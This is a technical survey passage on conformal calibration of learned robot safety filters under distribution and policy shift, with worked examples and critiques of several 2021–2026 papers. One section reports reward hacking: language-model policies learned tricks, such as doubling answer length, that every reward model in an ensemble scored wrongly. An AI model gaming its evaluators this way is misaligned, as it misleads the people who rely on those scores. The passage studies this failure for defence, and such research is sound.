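Suppose an engineer calibrates a robot on 80 runs with light objects and 20 with heavy ones, and half the objects in its new job are heavy. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for light objects and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for heavy ones, so each heavy run counts four times as much as a light one. The threshold then depends largely on the 20 heavy runs. A common formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 64 runs instead of 100.

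Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases over 5,000 random splits. Resampling the test cases to create a shift lowered coverage to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratio raised it to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample size was smaller.

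In practice, nobody knows the true ratio, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that an input is new, then $p/(1-p)$ is proportional to the ratio, and the method needs the ratio only up to a constant factor. This also worked, with 91.0% coverage. But the aerofoil data had only five input variables. The researchers acknowledge that estimating a ratio of high-dimensional densities is difficult, and a latent state can have hundreds of dimensions. The method also fails for inputs that could never have occurred during calibration, because no calibration case can represent them.

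A slippery road breaks the method's central assumption because the same action now takes the car somewhere different. The car may still meet the same positions and choose the same actions as before, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the weights make no correction.

### Adjusting the threshold after every error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the world changes. Their method needs to learn the true outcome soon after each prediction, and a robot usually does so when its next camera image arrives. At step $t$, the method sets the threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the scores so far. It then updates $\alpha_t$:

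$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to raise the threshold, and each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is an error.

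The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. All the intermediate values of $\alpha_t$ cancel, which leaves

$$
\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1 = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t)
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}
$$

The numerator on the right cannot grow without limit. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, no score can exceed it, and $\alpha_t$ has to rise again. If $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, every score counts as an error and it has to fall. Since a single update is always smaller than $\eta$, $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and therefore

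$$
\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta T}
$$

This bound holds for every possible sequence of data, including one chosen by an opponent. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so the average error rate is guaranteed to be within 0.017 of the target after 1,000 steps, but only within 0.34 after 50.

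The bound is looser than it needs to be for limiting excess errors, which is what matters for safety. Since $\alpha_t$ can fall by at most 0.25 from its starting value of 0.2, the number of errors never exceeds the target by more than $0.25/0.05 = 5$. There can therefore be at most 15 errors in 50 steps (30%) and 205 in 1,000 (20.5%).

A larger step size makes the method react faster but makes the threshold less stable. Reducing $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 loosens the bound after 1,000 steps from 0.017 to 0.161. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 share prices with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed $\alpha_t$ clearly failed on some of these series, such as the one for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In the examples they plot, the adaptive method's coverage over 500 trading days differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

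### Errors at the worst moment

The right average error rate over two years may be enough for an investor, but a few errors in a row can harm a robot. Suppose a robot's prediction errors shrink steadily as it slows down, and 80 predictions in a row are correct. With the settings above, $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.2 to 1, and the threshold becomes very low. If conditions then change suddenly, the method can make 25 errors in a row before $\alpha_t$ reaches zero. The error rate over all 105 steps is 24%, well within the bound. At 15 decisions per second, however, the filter is wrong for 1.7 seconds, perhaps just as the robot reaches the hazard.

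A method can meet a long-run coverage target without using the data at all. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) shows that prediction sets containing either every outcome or none can achieve exactly the right long-run coverage. For a 20% error rate, the method could include every outcome four times out of five and none the fifth time.

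Keeping the average error rate so close to the target has a drawback even if the world never changes. A perfectly calibrated method with an error rate of 20% makes 200 errors in 1,000 independent cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above never makes more than 205, so it has to move the threshold in response to chance. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) determine when this becomes harmful. They require the gap between the average error rate and the target to shrink at least as fast as $T^{-\beta}$ on every sequence of data. When the data are independent and their distribution doesn't change, a method that meets this requirement can still match the moment-to-moment accuracy of split conformal prediction to within a constant factor if $\beta$ is at most $1/2$, but not if it is larger. A constant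 step size corresponds to $\beta = 1$. Their proposed method uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when needed to keep the average error rate within its limits.

A stricter rule would allow at most $\alpha t$ errors by each step $t$. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, shows that this requires larger prediction sets even when the data distribution is known exactly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first nine sets must include every possible outcome, so a safety filter that followed this rule would have to use its fallback policy for the first nine steps. Liu notes that even this rule does not ensure coverage in every time window. After 1,000 steps without an error, it would allow 100 errors in a row.

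Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the threshold fixed for a while and checking for changes. If the number of errors since some earlier step differs too much from the expected number, their algorithm starts a new calibration. They prove that, for independent data, the algorithm's total deviation from the target coverage is close to the smallest possible, whether changes are abrupt or gradual. But a robot's successive states are not independent, and the proof uses a very high detection limit. If the algorithm has detected no change by step 1,093, it starts a round of 2,187 predictions. Even if every prediction in that round failed, it would not detect a change and would recalibrate only at the end of the round, about two and a half minutes later at 15 steps per second.

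### ACoFi: moving the switching threshold

Huriot and colleagues' filter, called ACoFi (Adaptive Conformal Filtering), applies adaptive conformal inference to the learned safety value. Let $Q(z_t,a_t)$ be the learned safety value of taking action $a_t$ in latent state $z_t$. Once the next camera image arrives, the filter can calculate a second estimate from the discounted safety Bellman equation:

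$$
R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z_t),\,V(z_{t+1})\}
$$

The nonconformity score is $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t,\,0\}$, the amount by which the first estimate was too optimistic. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a correction $q_t$. ACoFi accepts the task policy's action only if

$$
Q(z_t,a_t) \ge q_t+\gamma\delta+(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)
$$

where $\delta$ is the lowest safety value the designer wants to allow at the next state. If $Q$ is too high by at most $q_t$, then $R_t$ is at least $\gamma\delta+(1-\gamma)\ell(z_t)$. By the definition of $R_t$, it follows that $V(z_{t+1})$ is at least $\delta$.

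With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\delta = 0.1$, a current margin of 2 and a correction of 0.3, an action must have a value of at least 0.44, so an action with a value of 0.8 passes. If several overestimates raise the correction to 1, the minimum rises to 1.14, and the fallback policy replaces that action. After enough errors the correction becomes infinite, and the fallback policy takes over regardless of what the task policy proposes.

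Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, task-policy actions lead to a learned safety value below $\delta$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of all steps. They call this a soft guarantee. Mootz and colleagues note that it bounds a long-run average, unlike their own conformal bound. ACoFi does not need exchangeability, but its guarantee concerns the learned value. If that value is too high in dangerous states, ACoFi can meet its target even when the robot crashes.

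In their first test, a simulated Dubins car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The researchers trained the filter with constant speed and exact steering. They then varied the speed randomly between zero and twice its normal value, added random steering errors of up to a full steering command, or did both. The target error rate was 0.2 and the step size 0.05. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, over 16 runs. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value falls below 0.1.

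| Condition | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, fixed threshold | Unsafe, ACoFi | Fallback, fixed threshold | Fallback, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, and every run reached the goal five times. But ACoFi used the fallback policy more, and a higher fixed threshold might have had a similar effect. The disturbances were random around the values used in training, so on average the car's motion matched the model's predictions, which is an easier test than a road that always makes the car go faster.

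The second test, CarGoal, gives better evidence that adapting the threshold helps. A simulated car had to reach goals using camera images while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, where a step counts as unsafe if the learned value is below zero.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Fallback steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
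| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, target 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a target of 0.2, ACoFi allowed about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and used the fallback policy slightly less, so it must have intervened at better moments, at least as judged by the learned value. The car reached about five times as many goals without a filter as with either one. No collision counts are reported for either test, so the results do not show how much safer the car really was.

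### Measuring the world model's error directly

ACoFi compares one output of the learned value with another. Cao and Bansal argue that these can agree with each other and still both be wrong, so their filter measures the world model's error instead, as the distance $e_t = \lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$ between the observed and the predicted latent state. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$ for the ball in which the filter looks for the lowest safety value:

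$$
\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\,\le\, r_{t+1}} V(z), \qquad r_{t+1}=\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})
$$

If $\bar V$ is at or below the switching threshold, the fallback policy takes over. The filter searches for the lowest value in the ball by gradient descent, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. It can miss the lowest value if the learned function has several local minima.

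Without the cap $q_{\max}$, the ball could grow until it included latent states that correspond to nothing physical, and the filter would reject everything. Cao and Bansal set the cap from recorded runs, as Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold, but using prediction errors instead of disagreement. The permitted error rates are $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ within runs and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ between them. At the start of a run, when the filter has few errors to use, it uses the full capped radius.

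Their theorem combines the two methods. If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, then with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$

$$
\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[e_t>r_t] \ \le\ \alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}+\eta}{\eta T}
$$

The proof starts from the fact that an error larger than $r_t$ must exceed either the adaptive radius or the cap. Adaptive conformal inference limits how often errors exceed the adaptive radius, and the calibration runs limit how often they exceed the cap.

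In their simulation, Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$, $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.05$. For a run of 200 steps, the theorem then guarantees, with 95% probability, that the true latent state lies outside the ball in at most 38.5% of steps. The cap also brings back the exchangeability assumption that adaptive conformal inference had removed. If the world changes so much that most errors exceed $q_{\max}$, the ball cannot grow to cover them, and the run is no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. Even when the ball contains the true latent state, the safety value inside it may be wrong. Cao and Bansal state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee.

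### A slippery road

Their first test shows why the choice of signal matters. A simulated Dubins car drives onto a slippery patch that multiplies its speed by 1.5. The world model was trained on 1,500 runs without such a patch, so it underestimates how far the car travels in each step on the patch.

UNISafe treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, but the disagreement stayed below its calibrated threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also mapped the disagreement over different positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the patch. On a slippery road, the latent state and the proposed action can both be familiar, and all the ensemble's members had learned the old speed.

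ACoFi's score did not react either. It stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, so the switching threshold did not rise and the car crashed. The score could in principle have revealed the problem, because it uses the safety value of a state inferred from a new image. But the filter had learned that value from the world model's faulty predictions. At each step, the new estimate was at least as high as the old one, so the car appeared no less safe than before.

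The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. The ball grew, the lowest safety value inside it fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. This test illustrates how the three signals behave, but it does not measure failure rates.

### A vase and a tomato

For a larger comparison, Cao and Bansal simulated a robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which were failures. They then created mismatches between the model and the simulation by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by giving it camera images that were two or four steps old.

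Without these changes, their filter failed least often and succeeded about as often as the other filters. With them, it had the highest success rate and failed much less often than ACoFi or a plain latent filter. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often left the task unfinished, because it repeatedly classed the arm's state as unfamiliar and called the fallback policy until the arm stalled.

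Ensemble disagreement was therefore too low on the slippery road and too high for the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that the ensemble disagrees more on the arm's task because it involves more kinds of contact and a larger range of actions. Their filter also left more runs unfinished after the changes, because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention. They argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failed one, since the robot can still try again. This holds for a robot handling a vase on a shelf, but a car that stops on a motorway may not be safe.

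In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In the first condition, the recordings resembled the training data, and every filter prevented many of the failures. In the second, the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. ACoFi and the plain latent filter prevented few of these failures, while UNISafe and the filter by Cao and Bansal prevented many.

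In the third condition, the world model received images ten steps late, a delay of two thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal's filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any other. In one of their examples, ensemble disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold, probably because an old image of a familiar scene is still familiar. The prediction error was high because the arm's actions no longer matched what the images showed. The filter still plans from an outdated state, and compensates for the delay only by being more cautious.

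The replays favour UNISafe in one respect, because they continue with the recorded actions whatever the filter does and so cannot show the stalling that occurred in simulation. Cao and Bansal's filter took 40 milliseconds per decision, about twice as long as the others, but fast enough for an arm that makes 15 decisions per second.

### How long the filter takes to react

The ball can grow only after a prediction has failed, and a single failure may not be enough. Its radius is a quantile of all the errors so far, so one large error among many small ones hardly changes it.

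The update rule shows how long the delay can be. Suppose the filter has recorded 100 small errors, $\alpha_t$ is at its target of 0.2, and every error from now on is large. Each large error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and is added to the record. After three of them, the radius is the 96th smallest of 103 errors, which is still small. After the fourth, it is the 101st smallest of 104, which is large, so the ball expands. At 15 decisions per second, four errors take about a quarter of a second. If a run of good predictions had raised $\alpha_t$ to 0.4 beforehand, the ball would expand only after eight large errors, or about half a second.

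With only ten small errors on record and $\alpha_t$ at 0.2, a single large error is enough. The car in the slippery-road test reached the patch at step 10, so its filter could probably react faster than it would have after a long uneventful drive. An engineer could shorten the delay by calculating the radius only from recent errors or by choosing a larger step size, but either change would also make the filter react more strongly to harmless fluctuations.

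## What happens to the guarantee when the policy changes?

When engineers improve the task policy or adjust the safety filter's threshold, the robot starts to visit states and take actions that were rare in the calibration data. This is a policy-induced shift. It comes from the system itself, unlike a wet floor, which can occur whether or not a filter is running. The shift can repeat indefinitely because the threshold affects which actions the robot executes, those actions determine what data it collects, and a threshold recalculated from the new data changes the robot's actions again.

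*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that a correctly calibrated margin can even make a safe system unsafe. The paper's filters use control barrier functions, which are positive in safe states. A filter accepts an action only if the function would not fall too fast even if the model's prediction were wrong by a margin $r$.

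In the example, the system has one state variable $x$ and is safe while $x \ge 0$. The model predicts that a control $u$ moves $x$ at speed $u$, but the true speed is $-(1+x)u$, in the opposite direction. Suppose the calibration runs last one second, start between 0 and 1, and use a constant control of −0.1. The state rises, so every run is safe, and the 90% quantile of the model's largest error per run is 0.31. A filter with this margin requires a control of at least 0.31 at the boundary $x = 0$. The model predicts that this control will push the system back inside, but it actually pushes the system out. The model's error there is at least 0.62, twice the margin, because the filter requires a stronger control than the calibration runs used. A larger margin would not help, because the filter would then require an even stronger control, and the error would again be at least twice the margin.

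### How interventions change the data

Each time a filter replaces an action, it puts the robot on a path the task policy alone would not have taken. When Feldman and colleagues barred a drone's policy from the region they suspected was unsafe, the drone made its errors in new places. Engineers can calibrate on runs with the filter on, but those runs represent later ones only while the threshold and task policy stay the same.

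The data used to train a filter can have a similar gap. A latent filter usually learns its safety value from transitions made by the fallback policy, which may never grasp the bag. In use, the filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions, such as dragging the bag along the table. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that such actions are rare in its training data. Recorded data can also be misleading when the filter replaces an action, because the next state then results from the replacement. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a value function trained on the proposed action and that next state learns from a transition that never happened.

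One way to narrow the gap is to train the task policy with the filter switched on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) penalizes the difference between the proposed and filtered actions, so that the filter has to intervene less. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter and learn strategies that avoid needless interventions.

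*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a safety filter leads to the best safe policy, provided the filter prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible. A learned filter does not meet this condition. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a task policy on reward alone under a learned filter, describes the filter's safety value as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. If such a filter accepts a harmful action that earns a high reward, training will make the policy take that action more often.

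### Picking the best of what the filter accepts

A policy that chooses among several proposals can turn a low error rate into a high one, even without any training. Suppose 10% of proposed actions are unsafe and the filter misses 5% of these, so that 0.5% of all proposals are unsafe yet accepted. A policy that proposes one action at a time will execute an unsafe one about once in 200 proposals.

Now let the policy draw 100 independent proposals and execute the accepted one with the highest reward. If unsafe actions earn the most, the policy executes one whenever the 100 proposals include at least one missed hazard, which has a probability of

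$$
1-(1-0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39
$$

With 1,000 proposals, the probability is 99.3%. The filter still misses only 5% of hazards, the rate it was calibrated to, but the policy tends to choose the hazards it misses. Reducing the risk for 100 proposals to 1% would require a filter that misses no more than 0.1% of hazards, and calibrating it to that rate would take at least 999 recorded hazards. If reward were unrelated to safety, the chosen action would be unsafe only about 0.6% of the time, so the risk depends on how much reward harmful actions bring.

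A similar effect occurs when a policy maximises a learned score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a system that generates $K$ candidates and picks the one with the highest average score from an ensemble of $J$ models. If the errors have mean zero and are not heavy-tailed, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$
\sqrt{2v\ln K}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)
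$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each model's error and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 candidates, the bound is 3.0 for a single model and 2.4 for five. Even infinitely many models would reduce it only to 2.1, because averaging does not remove the error they share. With 10,000 candidates, the bound for five models rises to 3.3.

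Afrin and Shihab also tested five evaluator models on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers for each. At least one candidate was correct for 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10%. The ensemble still did slightly better than its individual members and overstated the quality of the chosen answer by less.

### Policies trained against a learned predictor

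Training searches far more thoroughly than picking from a list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, so that switching from one to the other improves the model's estimate but lowers the true value. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Some small change to a policy raises the model's estimate and lowers the true value, or the reverse, unless the two always increase in the same direction. In that case, the model ranks all policies correctly.

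The theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen limit. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a mild case, in which predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs on a task where a simulated two-link pendulum has to swing up. The paper attributes this to short predictions and replanning at every step.

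An uncertainty estimate can detect some of the exploitation that does occur. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot inside an ensemble world model. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited states where the model was less certain. A stronger penalty lowered the reward in the model and brought it closer to the reward in the simulator. *RENEW* (2026), which repairs world models with human preferences, also starts from the observation that exploitation is concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high.

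A penalty on disagreement cannot remove errors that the whole ensemble shares. The best evidence comes from language models trained to score well with an ensemble of reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), these policies learned several tricks that every ensemble member rewarded. In one test, answers became twice as long, and in another, a pattern that the reward models scored highly spread to about half of the outputs. According to the paper, training moved the policies towards outputs that all the reward models scored wrongly in the same way.

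*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles almost always did better than single reward models. With reinforcement learning, however, the policy could still exploit them unless training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

### Why reweighting whole runs breaks down

If engineers know how a new policy differs from the old one, they could try to correct for the change with the weighted conformal method of Tibshirani and colleagues. The weight of a recorded run is the probability of that run under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The world's own randomness is the same in both and cancels out, which leaves a product of action probabilities:

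$$
w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}
$$

Each run can be reweighted by the ratio of its action probabilities under the new and old policies, which requires no model of the environment. But the ratios multiply across steps, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a run, the weight after 50 steps is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$.

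Such weights can make the threshold useless, because the method includes the weight of the new run, whose score is still unknown. If 1,000 calibration runs have an average weight of 1 and the new run has a weight of 117, the new run holds 10.5% of the total weight, and the threshold is infinite for any permitted error rate of 10% or less. A finite threshold at a 5% error rate would require more than 2,200 calibration runs, or about 260,000 for runs of 100 steps.

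Reweighting single steps instead of whole runs avoids multiplying probability ratios over every step, but it requires knowing how often each policy visits each state, which depends on the system's unknown dynamics.

### Widening the safety radius

Another approach is to limit how much the scores can change. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a car must avoid a pedestrian who reacts to it. A fixed model predicts the pedestrian's path, and the car avoids every position within a radius $r$ of that prediction. If the radius shrinks, the car drives closer, and the pedestrian then behaves differently from the pedestrians in the calibration data.

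The method proceeds in episodes. In episode $j$, the car drives many times with policy $\pi_j$, and the researchers calculate the conformal quantile $q_j$ of the largest prediction errors. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, they use the 939th smallest error instead of about the 900th, which makes them 95% confident that the coverage for this policy is at least 90%. They then require the next radius to satisfy

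$$
r_{j+1} \ \ge\ q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert
$$

where $\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$ is the largest change in the car's controls at any time step and $\beta$ limits how strongly such a change can affect the pedestrian's path.

In the proof, both policies run with the same random choices by the pedestrian. The two paths then differ by at most $\beta\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$, and so do the prediction errors. Every run whose error was within $q_j$ under the old policy therefore stays within the wider radius $q_j + \beta\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$ under the new one. This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which allows for the worst possible change up to a given size.

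The next policy depends on the next radius, so the requirement is circular. The researchers solve it either by searching for the smallest radius that works or by using a number $\kappa$, which limits how much a change in the radius can feed back into the errors. When the measured errors are smaller than the current radius, the solution is

$$
r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}
$$

With a current radius of 2 metres, a measured quantile of 1 metre and $\kappa = 0.6$, the next radius is 1.375 metres. Simply recalibrating would shrink it to 1 metre in one step.

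In a simulation with a coverage target of 90%, the radius settled near 0.78, and the pedestrian's path stayed within it at that rate. When the threshold was recalibrated without the extra allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes but recovered once the radius stopped changing. A threshold calibrated once, on a pedestrian who did not react to the car, gave a radius of about 0.54 and coverage near zero.

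In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. It earned more reward as the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. But all the methods tested, including a fixed threshold, avoided every collision. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the change in policy. The simulation also used $\kappa = 0.6$, which meets the safety formula's condition of $\kappa < 1$ but not the condition of $\kappa < 1/3$ in the proof that the radius converges.

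The weak point is $\beta$, which depends on how strongly the pedestrian reacts and how deviations grow over time. Its formula contains a sum over all time steps. For a run of 50 steps, that sum is 50 if deviations persist unchanged and 1,164 if they grow by 10% per step. Compounding deviations therefore widen the radius. The researchers suggest estimating $\beta$ from data where necessary, but an estimate that is too low invalidates the proof.

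The 2026 paper with the reversed control extends this method to control barrier functions, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to several agents whose margins change.

### Staying close to a safe policy

If the new policy is at most $c$ times as likely as the old one to take any given action in any situation, the risk of harm from a single decision grows at most $c$-fold. This guarantee holds however other agents react. Picking the best of 100 proposals makes an action at most 100 times as likely, so the 0.5% risk in the earlier example could have grown to at most 50%, and it grew to 39%.

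Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy $\pi_0$ with an acceptable risk and a new policy $\pi$ trained for higher reward. They mix the two by capping the new policy's probabilities:

$$
\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \ \propto\ \min\{\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}
$$

Here $\beta$ is the cap, not the sensitivity bound from the car example. Suppose a robot's safe policy places an object gently 70% of the time, drops it 25% of the time and throws it 5% of the time, while the new policy's probabilities for these outcomes are 10%, 20% and 70%. With $\beta = 2$, the capped values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which become 25%, 50% and 25% when rescaled to add up to 1. The robot throws the object 25% of the time instead of 70%, but still five times as often as under the safe policy.

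To choose $\beta$, the algorithm starts with a low value, which gives nearly the safe policy, and raises it step by step. At each value, it estimates the risk by reweighting the recorded cases and adding a worst-case loss for the next, unknown case. It keeps the last value before the estimate first exceeds the permitted risk $\alpha$. Testing every value and keeping the highest one with an estimate within $\alpha$ would favour values whose risk was underestimated by chance.

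This search still uses the same data to choose the policy and to justify it, and the guarantee accounts for that with an extra term:

$$
\mathbb E[\text{loss}] \ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon
$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ if one calibration case were swapped for another. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 24%. The proof first compares the algorithm with an ideal one that also knows the next case, then uses $\varepsilon$ to limit the difference.

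Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, where a model had to choose its own training examples without picking too many from a forbidden region. The share of violations stayed at the 20% target, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than one trained without the restriction. In a harder test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing biological molecules, and the researchers retrained it after each round to earn higher scores. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible, but the method kept the infeasible share under control. Permitting rates above 60% produced slightly better sequences than setting no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

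These failure rates would be too high for a robot. The tests also used approximate weights, because the exact ones require a sum over all orderings of the data. The guarantee further assumes that the distribution of situations the policy faces stays the same. A robot's actions affect which situations it meets next, so an engineer would have to treat a whole run as one decision, and the ratios from each step would multiply. To keep the ratio for a 50-step run below 2, the new policy could make no action more than about 1.4% more likely at any step.

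### Calibrating by region

If the prediction error depends only on the current state and the planned actions, a new policy changes only how often each combination occurs. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide these combinations into regions and calibrate a separate error bound for each. Within a region, the new policy may still favour states that were rare in calibration. To bound this effect, Wang, Feng and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the error distributions at any two points is at most $L_R$ times the distance between the points. The distribution of errors in a region of diameter $\Delta$ can then change by at most $L_R\Delta$, whatever the policy does there.

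To compensate, they raise the quantile by $L_R\Delta$. With a permitted error rate of 15% and $L_R\Delta = 0.05$, they use the 90% quantile instead of the 85% quantile. If $L_R\Delta$ reaches 0.15, the method gives no usable bound. Smaller regions reduce $L_R\Delta$ but leave fewer calibration cases in each. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 cases for a car approaching a crosswalk, and dividing a latent state with hundreds of dimensions into small regions would be infeasible.

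The researchers tested the method in a simulator in which pedestrians react to the car, with 200 runs per setting. It succeeded in 99.5%, 99.5% and 100% of runs with one, five and nine pedestrians, compared with 97%, 92.5% and 93.5% for a planner that adjusted its bounds only after errors occurred, as in adaptive conformal inference. The car also drove faster with the new method, but each decision took about 0.1 seconds, roughly three to five times as long as with the other planner. When the researchers added wind resistance to the car's motion, both methods succeeded in every run.

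With $L_R$ set to zero, which leaves ordinary calibration by region, the collision rate was about 3.5%. Raising $L_R$ reduced the rate to 0.3%. Any wider margin could have had this effect, so the result does not show that the assumed $L_R$ was correct. The researchers acknowledge that the error distribution can change abruptly, such as when a pedestrian who was giving way decides to cross. An engineer would then need a much larger $L_R$, at least for that region.

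### Recalibrating during fine-tuning

Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertain to Safe*, recalculate the bound while training the policy. Their method, SafeDiffCon, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a sequence of controls and the states they should lead to. The method takes a conformal quantile of the errors in the model's predicted safety scores and uses it as a margin. Training favours sequences that achieve the goal and whose predicted score is still safe after adding this margin. For each new task, the researchers fine-tune the model again on its own outputs, with the margin included.

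The calibration data come from old, often unsafe controls, so the method weights each case by how much more likely the new model is to generate it. With the correct weights, the coverage proof for weighted conformal prediction would apply. But these probabilities are hard to calculate, so the researchers replace them with a simple function of each case's performance and safety. Their justification assumes that the model's distribution is still close to that of the original data, apart from the intended reweighting, and repeated fine-tuning can break this assumption. The formula as written in the paper also multiplies each error by its weight, instead of using the weight to set how much the case counts. The standard proof does not cover this formula, which would shrink every error a hundredfold with 100 equally weighted cases.

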